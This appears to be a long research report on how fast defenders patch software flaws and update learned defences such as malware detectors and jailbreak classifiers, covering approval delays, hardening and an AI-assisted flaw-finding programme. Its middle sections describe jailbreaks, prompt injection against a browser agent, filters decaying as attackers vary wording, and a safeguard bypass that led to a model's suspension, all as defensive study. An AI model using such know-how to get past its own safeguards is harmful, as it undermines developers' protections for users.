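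Defenders can fix critical flaws sooner by changing the order of their work, without any extra capacity. In *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, Stucke (2026) uses repair records from several software projects to estimate that handling the most severe flaws first would shorten the wait for critical ones by 227 days at Apache, a large family of open-source projects, and by 59 days at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The estimates come from public bug trackers, not trials in companies, and less urgent repairs would presumably wait longer. Still, the estimated savings are many times larger than any plausible saving from faster approval.

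Abbasi instead argues that no incremental investment in staff, tools or process can close the gap, and that defenders need autonomous repair. His main evidence is that organisations have never closed more than about 40% of listed cases in the first week after detection, a share that barely moved in four years. Verizon suggests this may be a "speed of light" for any process limited by human triage, maintenance windows and approval. Alex Pinto, the DBIR's lead author, told IT Brew's *By the numbers* that "patch faster" was no longer an argument because it was impossible.

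They may be right that people can't keep up with these volumes by hand. But the first-week figure combines triage, maintenance windows and approval, so we can't tell from it which of them sets the limit. And if the load has outgrown capacity, more capacity would help, either from staff or from machines that do the testing and installing while a person still signs off. Qualys' figures improved at nearly every point between 2022 and 2024, a period in which Abbasi himself says tools and processes got better. Pinto advises limiting what attackers can reach, for example by dividing up networks. A simulation in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) gives this some support, since in networks built around a few central machines, such divisions could limit an attack's spread more than faster repair alone.

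### Flaws waiting for somebody to fix them

The longest wait may be for the software's makers to produce a patch, before customers have anything to approve. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that its AI models have found. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported VulnCheck's count of 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, which means about 4% had a recorded fix. The final share may be higher, because some reports may have been recent and some fixes may not have been recorded yet. But a company that uses the affected software can't shorten this wait by approving patches faster, because the ledger shows no patch for most of these flaws.

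In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) explain why flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. AI has made it easy to produce a report of a possible flaw. The recipient must then reproduce the problem, work out whether an attacker could reach it, check which versions it affects, write or review a patch and ship a release without breaking anything. In one two-week campaign, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports about Firefox, of which Mozilla accepted 22 as real vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues assume that each report takes between half an hour and two hours to check. At that rate, Mozilla would have spent about two and a half to ten hours on checking for each real flaw, before any repair work.

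Mozilla, which has paid staff and a well-developed testing system, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026. Many open-source maintainers do this work unpaid in the evenings and at weekends. The non-profit Center for Internet Security reports in *Security Stagflation* that backlogs have led some bug-reporting programmes to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool.

Reviewing a patch is human approval in the sense that the maintainer decides whether to accept it. But most of the time goes into investigating, and somebody or something has to do that work if the patch is to be any good. Letting an AI system merge its own patches unread would save the maintainer hours, but nobody would be checking the patches. If AI could do the investigation reliably, the maintainer could approve the result in minutes. Projects are short of skilled work, and if they blamed the delay on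 sign-off, they would remove the approval step instead of addressing that shortage.

### Organisations that can't go faster

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for firms that depend on old software, employ few security staff and struggle to install patches quickly. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Firms without such a policy are unlikely to have an elaborate approval process, and in many small ones updates probably wait because no one is responsible for installing them.

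This neglect may have made economic sense. Attacks used to require skilled people, who were far outnumbered by vulnerable companies, so an unremarkable company could expect to be left alone. Murphy and Stone argue that AI removes this protection by making each attack cheaper, and that trailing-edge firms would need to become faster than today's best defenders because exploits will arrive sooner. They expect many firms to invest only after suffering serious damage. The indiscriminate PaperCut campaign, which hit many schools, came a year after their paper and fits their prediction that unremarkable targets would lose this protection.

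At the health agency that Dissanayake and colleagues studied, many of the oldest systems ran critical medical services. Upgrading them was expensive and risky, and some of the resulting delays lasted months. Even routine patching could overrun. On one day in 2017, the team had completed only 73% of the planned installations by late morning and had to arrange two more maintenance windows. When a ban on changes disrupted the usual schedule, staff spent 15 to 20 hours a month rearranging it.

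Industrial equipment is harder still to patch. A production line or power station may stop only for planned maintenance, possibly once a year, and the operator may need the equipment maker to confirm that a patch is safe. If the next shutdown is in August, a patch approved instantly in February still has to wait six months. Verizon found that attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 38% of manufacturing breaches with a known starting point, compared with 31% overall and 20% in healthcare. Those figures don't separate factory machinery from office computers, so they can't show that slow patching on the factory floor was responsible.

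Devices that their makers no longer support usually receive no patches. Their owners can replace them, isolate them from the network or, in some cases, pay for extended support. Without a patch, the time to fix in the exposure formula has no end, whether or not a human must approve updates.

### Three days for the worst flaws

The US government has responded by shortening its deadlines for a small group of flaws. On 10 June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires federal civilian agencies to rank each flaw by whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. According to CyberScoop, an agency must fix a flaw that meets all four criteria within three days and check whether an attacker has already broken in. CISA's 2021 directive on exploited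 flaws gave agencies two weeks by default to fix recent ones.

Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new deadlines. FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for the government, has set the same date for suppliers to adopt matching rules. No results yet show whether agencies can comply. SecurityWeek notes that the earlier rules didn't penalise agencies for missing deadlines, which is not encouraging. In 2023 data covering organisations in general, more than 60% of repairs to listed flaws came after CISA's deadline (Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate*).

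The directive requires fast fixes only for the flaws that matter most. CISA analyzed one large agency and found, according to Paubox, that 1% of its flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Deferring the 60% frees staff to work on the 1%, much as Stucke's reordering would.

A three-day deadline also makes approval time matter more. Three days of approval were a small part of the illustrative 43-day cycle, but here they would use up all the time allowed. An agency that cuts everything else to two days has one day left for approval. As organisations speed up the other steps, approval will take up a larger share of the total time, so the case against it is strongest for the fastest defenders.

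### Approval, labour or downtime?

Labour shortages and the need to avoid downtime appear to delay most updates more than approval does. Software makers have thousands of reported flaws to investigate, and some small organisations have nobody assigned to patching. Hospitals, factories and anyone running servers that people rely on all day have trouble taking systems offline to update them. Approval adds to these delays, sometimes by weeks, but nothing published shows that finished and tested fixes spend most of the update cycle waiting for it. The claim that human approval is the main cause of delay is therefore unproven, and probably false for a typical 43-day repair.

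That judgement rests on weak evidence about approval itself. The large datasets from Verizon and Qualys record when a repair starts and ends, but not the steps in between. The one detailed study covers two organisations, ends in 2021 and includes only tasks that were already late. Approval may also cause delay indirectly, for example if a team patches monthly because getting permission more often would be too tedious. Many companies could measure approval delays from their own records, because their change-management software typically stores the time of each request, approval and installation. A study of those times across a few hundred organisations, with emergency patches counted separately, would show how long approval takes.

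## How quickly can an AI model used for defence be updated?

Malware detectors and the filters around chatbots are learned defences. Analysts label examples as harmful or harmless, and a model trains on them until it can judge new cases. The chatbot filters, usually called classifiers, check users' requests, the chatbot's answers or both. They exist largely to stop jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model give help its developer trained it to refuse.

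The threat changes over time, so the owners of a learned defence have to keep updating it. How long an update takes depends on which layer of the defence they change.

Blocking rules and settings are the quickest to change, because a new version takes effect as soon as the machines load it. Cloudflare, which screens traffic for many websites, gives its bot detectors a file of rules and parameters. According to ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, Cloudflare updates this file every five minutes because bots keep changing their behaviour.

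Some filters also compare each new request with the most similar examples in a store of known attacks. Adding an example to the store requires no training, so it could take minutes.

Retraining a small classifier takes longer, since the team needs fresh data, a training run and tests. In an experiment for *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Huang and colleagues retrained a jailbreak filter every week. The filter was a language model with three billion parameters, small enough to train on a single Nvidia processor.

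A large model is the slowest to change, because its developer must retrain it and then retest everything else it does. Piet and colleagues note that the safety training of deployed chatbots is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. A separate filter lets the developer respond without first retraining the chatbot.

### How fast learned defences decay

The best-known measurement, *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), is now old. It tested published Android malware detectors on 129,728 apps, a tenth of them malware. Earlier tests had often mixed apps from different years, so a detector could be trained on malware from 2016 and tested on malware from 2014. *TESSERACT* trained the detectors only on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the following two years.

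They used the F1 score, which combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025.

| Study | Defence | Trained on | Measure | No time gap | Later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendlebury and colleagues | Android detector A | 2014 | F1 | 0.91 | 0.58 (2015–16) |
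| Pendlebury and colleagues | Android detector B | 2014 | F1 | 0.83 | 0.32 (2015–16) |
| Haque and colleagues | Android detector | 2013–14 | F1 | 0.97 | 0.59 (2016–17), 0.47 (2018–25) |
| Piet and colleagues | Jailbreak filter | First month of 2023 data | Attacks missed | 0.2% | 5.5% (nine months on) |

The detector that Haque and colleagues tested missed about 2% of malware at first, 51% in 2016–17 and 64% after that, while its false alarm rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. A company that judged such a detector by users' complaints about false alarms would think it was improving.

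These figures allow a rough estimate of how much waiting for approval weakens a defence. The share of missed malware rose by about 49 percentage points in the two years or so after training, or about half a point a week. The jailbreak filter's misses rose by about 0.14 points a week. If decay were steady, a week's wait would let through one more in every 200 malicious apps, or one more in every 700 jailbreaks. By the earlier formula for drift and lag, this drift is slow enough that a defence updated a week late is still useful.

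Decay is uneven, though. Haque and colleagues' scores for 2016–17 varied widely around their average. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) reports that regular retraining on two-month windows kept accuracy near 98% for four malware families, but accuracy for a fifth family fell to 60% in the middle of the year. None of the drift measures in that study reliably predicted such drops.

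The jailbreak figures may also understate the threat from today's attackers, because Piet and colleagues used jailbreaks that people wrote in 2023 and assumed that the attackers weren't trying to get around the filter.

### Labels take more work than signatures

According to *Trident* (2026), the usual remedy for drift is for experts to periodically label selected new samples and retrain the detector on them. Updates therefore depend on human work well before anyone approves the result.

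In tests by Pendlebury and colleagues, retraining two detectors every month with every new app labelled raised one detector's score from 0.58 to 0.82 and the other's from 0.32 to 0.68. This required 71,988 labels over two years, or about 3,000 a month. The researchers cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day by hand, so each month's labels would take more than 37 days. Approving the retrained model instantly wouldn't help a company that was still labelling last month's apps.

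Fortunately, most of the labels turn out to be unnecessary. With labels for only the 10% of apps that the detector was least sure about, the scores were 0.80 and 0.66. That is about four days' labelling a month. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, found much the same for Windows malware. Their detector averaged an F1 of 0.66 without retraining, 0.91 with every new file labelled and 0.90 with the best-chosen 10%. (Some of the gap between 0.66 and 0.91 may come from their joining two datasets collected in different ways.)

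Letting a detector label its own training data is a shortcut that worked in one experiment but not in another. Minnei and colleagues found that it was worse than not updating the detector at all. The detector's F1 fell to 0.61 at best, because each new version learned from the previous version's mistakes. But in Piet and colleagues' experiment, weekly retraining on the filter's own labels worked as well as retraining on human labels. Both versions caught 99.7% of jailbreaks while wrongly blocking one harmless request in a thousand, compared with 95.8% for a filter that was never updated.

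The difference probably comes from the starting point and the speed of drift. The jailbreak filter began with a month of human labels and was already very accurate, so nearly all of its own labels were right. When Piet and colleagues started it with only a week of human labels, self-labelling did slightly worse than no retraining (97.5% against 98.0%, with one harmless request in a hundred wrongly blocked).

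Human labels also made the timing of updates much less important. In the runs that began with a week of labels, lengthening the update interval from one week to two months lowered the human-labelled filter's detection rate by only 0.2 percentage points. The self-labelled filter, which was less accurate to begin with, lost 1.8 points. At least when drift is slow, a team that has people label its data can update less often with little loss in detection.

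Self-labelling worked poorly against completely new attacks. For two types of machine-generated jailbreak that were new to the filter, it caught only 10% and 14% of the attempts that produced harmful answers. A separate monitor, which judged prompts by their effect on a model instead of their wording, caught 51% and 79%. Piet and colleagues suggest that analysts could use the monitor to find new kinds of attack and add them to the filter's training data.

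Teams can also retrain only when the incoming data change. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) compared this with retraining on a fixed schedule and got similar accuracy from far fewer new models, which would also leave fewer for a person to approve. They say the process could easily be fully automated. Their drift detectors do work without labels, but the malware classifiers still need labels for retraining.

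### Learning from one attack

Retraining on months of data suits gradual drift, but when a new type of attack appears, a defence has only a few examples to learn from at first. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that measures how much a defence can learn from those examples.

Peng and colleagues used six types of jailbreak against three language models, each with a filter that read incoming requests. For each type, they gave the defence one or a few successful attacks to adapt to. To add to these examples, they had another language model make 1,000 attempts per type to write similar attacks. They then tested the updated defence on new attacks of the same type and on altered versions meant to imitate attackers who adjust to a new defence. They also counted how often the updated system refused ordinary requests.

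They compared five ways to update the defence, none of which changed the chatbot's own weights:

- A language model writes text-matching rules that block the attack.
- The filter looks up the five most similar known attacks before it judges a request.
- A very small classifier trains on numerical summaries of the text.
- The filter itself, a language model with eight billion parameters, undergoes further training.
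- A language model writes an extra instruction for the chatbot that neutralises the attack.

Further training of the filter worked best. Training on one example of each attack type cut successful attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and altered versions by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly. The text-matching rules also cut attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 15, but did noticeably worse on altered versions. A rule may therefore hold off an attack for a while, but attackers who vary their wording can get past it sooner than they would get past a retrained filter.

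Adding the extra examples cut the share of attacks that succeeded against the retrained filter from about 12% to about 1.3%. A machine can generate such examples quickly, whereas collecting more real attacks would mean waiting for more people to be harmed.

The benchmark measures how many examples a defence needs, not how many hours an update takes. It also assumes that someone can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their approach suits low-stakes failures, which a developer can fix before much harm builds up. If a single answer could help somebody cause a catastrophe, a fast update after the first successful jailbreak would come too late, whether or not it needed human approval.

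### Updates to real safeguards

Later work focused more on filters that stay effective without constant updates. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described filters on both requests and answers, though Piet and colleagues point out that the system didn't address drift. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports a successor that needs a fortieth of the computing of a comparable baseline and refuses 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got it to answer all eight forbidden test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Much of the reduction in computing comes from a cascade, in which the classifier that needs more computing examines only content that a lighter one has flagged.

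Even so, attackers who adapt to published defences keep defeating them. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked across many kinds of request.

The best-documented update under pressure concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a retrained classifier on 30 June, and the model returned the next day. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

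Eighteen days is long compared with the weekly retraining in Piet and colleagues' experiment. Anthropic's account doesn't divide the time between training, testing and working with the government, so we can't tell how much of the delay was due to approval. Suspending the model was a fast response that kept users from being exposed to the weakness during the slower update, but it also left them without the service.

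The danger posed by the bypass is disputed. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do everything the Amazon report described, but officials considered the bypass serious enough to restrict the model. People had to settle that disagreement before the model could return, and faster training wouldn't have settled it.

A second update to the same model was less urgent. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and wanted to let the harmless ones through. Its staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked the result. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the work took "several weeks" and cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. Most of the steps other than retraining involved deciding what the classifier should do.

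Developers also change the large models themselves. In December 2025, OpenAI updated the agent in its Atlas web browser with a newly trained model after its own automated testing uncovered a new class of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. OpenAI calls this process a "rapid response loop", but Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

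By July 2026, OpenAI had built GPT-Red, an AI system that attacks the company's own models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) says that GPT-Red runs far more attacks than a human team could. OpenAI used these attacks to train GPT-5.6 before release, so the model had already adapted to some attacks before any outsider tried them.

### What an approver has to check

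Someone who approves a software patch mainly wants to know whether it fixes the flaw and whether it breaks anything else. A retrained model is harder to judge because nobody can read its weights and see what has changed. The approver has to rely on tests, though much of the testing can be automated.

False alarms are the most obvious concern. If a filter checks ten million requests a day and wrongly blocks 0.05% of them, it refuses 5,000 reasonable requests. An update that raises the rate to 0.15% adds another 10,000 a day. A computer can measure the new rate by running the updated filter on stored ordinary requests. It can also adjust the filter's threshold until the rate returns to its old level, as Peng and colleagues did.

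A filter's measured refusal rate depends on the requests used to test it. Peng and colleagues trained and tested their filter on ordinary requests from the same source, and they say this probably explains part of the low refusal rate. An automated check would still have passed the filter, but a human reviewer might have asked for a test on requests from another source.

The new version may also have lost some of the old one's abilities. In one of Piet and colleagues' tests, retraining on only the half of the data that the filter was least sure about cut its detection rate from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below that of a filter that had never been retrained. Replaying old attacks would catch this kind of loss automatically, and a small classifier may need little other testing. A large model also writes code, translates and answers medical questions, and training it to resist one attack could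 damage any of these abilities. Testing them all takes longer and will still miss some of the damage.

Poisoned data, meaning training examples that an attacker has planted or corrupted, are harder to detect. Software can check where each example came from and compare the new model's classifications with a small set of trusted labels. But an attack nobody has seen before has no trusted label, so an expert may have to examine the example.

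Automated attackers such as GPT-Red can test whether the update stops the attack and its variants. Outside testers are slower but may think of attacks that the developer didn't. OpenAI describes working in rounds with the UK's AI Security Institute, which attacked a prototype, then attacked it again after OpenAI had strengthened it.

After these tests, someone still has to decide what the filter should block. Finding software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, and Anthropic sorts such uses into four categories, from prohibited to benign. It deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Tests can't determine how wide that margin should be, because that depends on how many users it is acceptable to frustrate to prevent one attack.

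This judgement is usually easier when an update makes a filter stricter. If the change is a mistake, users complain and the developer can reverse it, though blocking the wrong thing can do serious damage where people depend on the service. If a developer wrongly loosens a filter on dangerous biology, it can't take back the answers the model has already given. Attacks create pressure to tighten filters, but loosening one can generally wait, so developers often have time to review the updates that most need careful approval.

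### Where waiting for approval hurts

The table below shows what share of the total delay comes from a one-day approval. The times for the rest of the update are illustrative, though the first matches Cloudflare's refresh interval and the third matches Piet and colleagues' weekly schedule.

| Layer | Rest of the update | Approval's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking rule | 5 minutes | 99.7% |
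| Stored example | 1 hour | 96% |
| Small classifier | 7 days | 12.5% |
| Large model | 90 days | 1% |

Waiting for approval puts defenders at a disadvantage when they update rules and stored examples, which are also the layers they need most when an attack is new. If a filter catches 10% of a new type of jailbreak, about 900 of every 1,000 attempts made during the day's wait will get past it. Under the slow drift that Piet and colleagues measured, waiting a week lets through only one or two more per 1,000.

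An on-call reviewer who answers within an hour would remove most of this disadvantage for an occasional emergency rule. A file that refreshes every five minutes would need 288 approvals a day, so people can approve the process that produces it but not each version.

For small classifiers, waiting a day for approval usually matters little, because labelling, training and testing take longer and the threat changes slowly. The wait would matter more if a team could retrain in an hour and attackers kept varying their wording to get around its temporary rules. *Rapid Response* suggests that a filter can learn enough from one example to make such a fast update worthwhile, so approval could become the main delay for teams that automate everything else.

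Updating a large model takes months, so waiting a day or even a week for approval adds little delay. A faster layer of defence has to hold off the attack in the meantime. A bad update could also damage everything the model does.

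## Can defenders avoid the race by hardening systems or finding flaws first?

A defender who starts an update only after learning of a threat has to race whoever is already using it. Defenders can avoid some of these races by hardening systems or by finding and fixing flaws before any attacker knows about them. Hardening means setting up systems in advance so that an intruder can't get in or gains little by doing so. Both approaches take a lot of human work, but that work can start long before an attack.

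### Defences that work at any speed

Speed helps attackers partly because it lets them make more attempts before anyone reacts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a single attempt will probably fail, but at least one of 500 will almost certainly succeed. If the chance is zero, extra attempts don't help. Hutchins bases his case for proactive defence on this point, with stolen passwords as his main example.

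A Windows computer may keep a scrambled form of a user's password in memory when they log in remotely. An intruder who controls the computer can sometimes copy the scrambled password and use it to log in elsewhere. Credential Guard, a Windows feature, keeps such secrets in a separate area that the ordinary operating system can't read, so the intruder has nothing useful to copy, however fast they search.

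Unique passwords limit the damage when one leaks. Companies often set up hundreds of computers with the same local administrator password, so a thief who gets it from one can log in to all of them. Microsoft's LAPS tool gives each computer its own password, so a stolen one works only on the computer it came from.

Segmentation divides a network into groups of machines and restricts the traffic between them. In an undivided network of 1,000 machines, an intruder on one can try to attack the other 999. If firewalls split the network into 20 isolated groups of 50, the intruder can reach only 49. Hutchins points out that most office computers rarely need to connect to each other directly, so a company could often block connections to those 49 as well. Real networks need some openings between groups, so segmentation usually leaves a few routes for an intruder to find.

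Reducing internet exposure works the same way against outside attackers. If a print server accepts connections only from inside the office, an attacker scanning the internet can't reach it, even if it has an unpatched flaw. An intruder already on the office network can still reach it.

In older programming languages such as C, a mistake can let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it, which attackers can sometimes use to take control. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these memory errors by checking how a program uses memory. They are the kind of flaw that AI finds most easily, because a crash confirms that the flaw is real. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, classifies 17% of recently published flaws as memory errors, and 36% of flaws in the products of 13 large, mostly technology, organisations. Rewriting those products in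 a memory-safe language would therefore remove about a third of their flaws, but not mistakes such as a missing permission check.

Hardening inside the network also lets a defender lose a patching race without suffering much harm. In the earlier example, a system left unpatched for 15 days had a 14% chance of a break-in. If half of all break-ins do serious damage, the chance of serious damage is 7%. Saving two days by dropping approval would lower it to about 6%. Hardening that lets only one break-in in 20 do serious damage would lower it to 0.7%, with approval still in place. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone could accept that defenders patch too slowly and still reject the premise that the slower side loses.

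### Losing to human attackers

Hutchins argues that companies relying on reactive defence were losing before attackers had AI. Many companies depend on a security operations centre, a team that monitors and investigates alerts. In his experience, security software often alerts the company to an intruder, but the company doesn't act in time. Staff have to sort the alert from many false ones, declare an incident, discuss the response and remove the intruder, which can take days. Even if an AI system sorts alerts in a millisecond, a company that needs 30 minutes to remove an intruder will be too late if the intruder moves to other systems in 29 minutes, the average time.

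Most of the time taken to contain a September 2026 attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure passed after the attack was detected. According to an analysis by the security company Symantec, relayed by Coker (2026) in *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*, the institute detected the attack after 19 minutes, but 19 hours passed before the response began, and containment took nine more. Detection took about 1% of the total, so faster detection would have saved at most 19 minutes.

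Hutchins also doubts that defenders' AI agents will outpace attackers' agents. An attacking agent needs to check little more than whether its last step worked, while a defending agent has to find the intruder, work out what the intruder has taken, choose a remedy and check that it worked, without shutting down services that people need.

These arguments concern response time, and Hutchins supports them mostly from experience. A comparison of how often hardened and unhardened organisations suffer serious breaches would settle the matter, but he doesn't make one. His explanation of why protected credentials and separate passwords work doesn't depend on that comparison, though, or on his outdated claim that AI-run attacks are rare.

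Dick O'Brien, an analyst at Symantec, gives similar advice even though he believes AI has nearly closed the window for patching. According to Coker, O'Brien observed that attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws began 19 minutes after disclosure. He wants companies to measure how quickly they can limit the harm from an exploit instead of how quickly they patch. His suggestions include giving every AI agent and access token the fewest permissions it needs, and inspecting data before it leaves a device. A company can do both before anyone has found the flaw. O'Brien also cites the Zero Day Clock's forecast that attackers will need only a minute by 2027. That forecast is weak, for the reasons given earlier, but his advice would be sound even if attackers needed a month.

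### The NCSC's judgement

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) on 24 November, in response to a marked rise in attacks by AI agents since September. The NCSC concluded that nearly everything it had seen "can be prevented by implementing cyber security best practice" (quoted in Johnson, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Its recommendations include zero trust, in which being inside the network isn't enough to gain access to a system.

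Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found attackers still exploiting known kinds of weakness, but AI agents had reduced defenders' margin for error. The agents search exhaustively and can find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. They also make a lot of noise, which helps defenders detect them, though the NCSC warns that later tools may be stealthier.

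This is good evidence for hardening, because the NCSC sees a wide range of real incidents and has no product to sell. But "best practice" includes patching. Johnson reports that organisations should have patched many of the weaknesses sooner, so some victims did lose a race, though one slow enough to win with a human approving every patch. The NCSC doesn't give separate figures for attacks that hardening would have stopped and attacks that needed a patch.

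The judgement also covers only attacks that the NCSC knows about, which are less likely to include quiet uses of unknown flaws. The attackers it describes use cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, and the judgement may not hold for stronger models. In early December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier AI changes the risks for every organisation.

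Martin reports that David Chismon, who co-wrote the November post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* takes much the same view. One of Chismon's reasons is that autonomous defensive systems aren't yet mature enough to rely on. So even an expert who thinks attackers have the advantage can consider it too early to hand defence over to machines.

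### Project Glasswing

Hardening limits what attackers can do with a flaw. Software makers can also try to find flaws before attackers do, and in 2026 some of them had a large advantage. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. The organisations could use it only for defence, on their own code and on open-source software.

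Mosk studied 13 of these organisations: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, IBM, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. IBM joined in May, and the others had access from the launch or a few weeks before it. Mosk's main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's rules barred from using any of its models. Mosk also followed a second comparison group of 26 large firms from other countries, but only until May, because some of them may have gained access when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June.

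Mosk measured how much each group's disclosures changed after the launch and attributed the difference between the groups to Mythos. Before the launch, a Glasswing firm disclosed about 29 flaws a month on average. In the six months after the launch, disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or 36 more flaws per firm each month. The increase was largest for flaws that could do the most damage. Disclosures of complex flaws that no automatic test can confirm rose about as much as those of simple flaws.

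The firms don't seem to have been clearing out old reports. The median time between reserving a flaw's CVE number and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months didn't change. The number of flaws credited to the firms' own staff rose from about four per firm per month to 32.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Compared with the 26 non-Chinese firms, disclosures rose by only about 40%. This comparison covers a shorter period, which probably explains part of the gap, since the rise relative to Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months. In another test, Mosk allowed for the Glasswing firms' access to Claude Opus 4.6, a public model that Chinese firms couldn't use either, and the estimated effect of Mythos fell to about 63%. That may be too low, because the test attributes the March rise to Opus, though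 some partners were already using Mythos then.

Mosk found that the Glasswing firms, relative to other firms, fixed flaws at least as quickly as before when the reports came from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the software's makers. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, still took a median of one day to release a fix.

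However, these records cover only flaws that somebody has fixed and disclosed. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. The 13 firms disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month, and at that rate publishing 10,000 would take 21 months. So Glasswing may have added to the repair backlog even though the fixes that appeared came as quickly as before.

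Some of the benefit may have spread to other software. Independent researchers didn't have Mythos, and those who had specialised in the Glasswing firms' code now had to compete with it. Mosk estimates that a researcher who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, but about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. The fall in reports may partly reflect an earlier trend.

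### Did attackers lose anything?

Making more flaws public could have helped attackers, so Mosk looked at the share of disclosed flaws that attackers were known to have used. The table shows how this share changed at the Glasswing firms relative to each comparison group. The starting shares differ because the two comparisons cover different periods.

| When attackers used the flaw | Share before launch | Change relative to Chinese firms | Share before launch | Change relative to large non-Chinese firms |
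|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one month of disclosure | 1.4% | −0.9 points | 1.6% | −0.6 points (not significant) |
| Within three months of disclosure | 1.7% | −0.8 points (not significant) | 1.9% | −1.2 points |
| By the day of disclosure (zero-days) | 1.2% | −0.8 points | 1.4% | −0.9 points |

Only the fall in zero-days is statistically significant in both comparisons. A newly disclosed flaw was about 70% less likely to be a zero-day in the first comparison and 60% in the second. Mosk calls the decline in exploitation suggestive rather than established, because there were only 13 Glasswing firms.

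But of the flaws that the Glasswing firms disclosed each month, attackers used about 6.5 within three months, both before and after the launch. Before the launch, the firms disclosed roughly 340 flaws a month, so attackers used 1.9% of them. If disclosures double and attackers still use 6.5, the share falls to just under 1%, although customers face as many attacks as before.

This effect is especially strong for zero-days. Firms often learn of a zero-day because somebody has noticed an attack, whereas a flaw found by searching code usually has no known attack. Adding thousands of flaws found by searching lowers the share of zero-days even if Mythos never finds a flaw before an attacker does.

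A constant count could mean that attackers would never have used the extra flaws, in which case finding them prevented nothing. It could also mean that attackers would have found and used some of them later. Mosk thinks such a benefit would take time to appear, because attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used in mid-2026 before the launch. The Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect within six months. The data rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

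The result is still somewhat reassuring because publishing many more flaws didn't lead to a surge of attacks, even though the number with public exploit code rose by about two thirds. The new flaws also scored as high as earlier ones on a widely used forecast of whether attackers will exploit a flaw, so a company that relied on it would have rushed to patch many flaws that nobody attacked in the first three months.

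The Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison group. They are mostly much smaller, they must follow Chinese disclosure rules, and they had domestic AI models. Evidence that attackers have used a flaw in a Chinese product appears a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for Glasswing firms. Only eight flaws in Chinese products counted as exploited within three months during the main study period, so the comparison of attack rates rests on very few cases. The other comparison group avoids most of these problems but covers only two months after the launch.

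Mosk couldn't observe whether users installed the fixes. Even when a software maker finds a flaw before attackers do, publishing the patch starts a new race between attackers and its customers. If customers take 43 days to install the patch, attackers have that long to study it.

### How long a head start lasts

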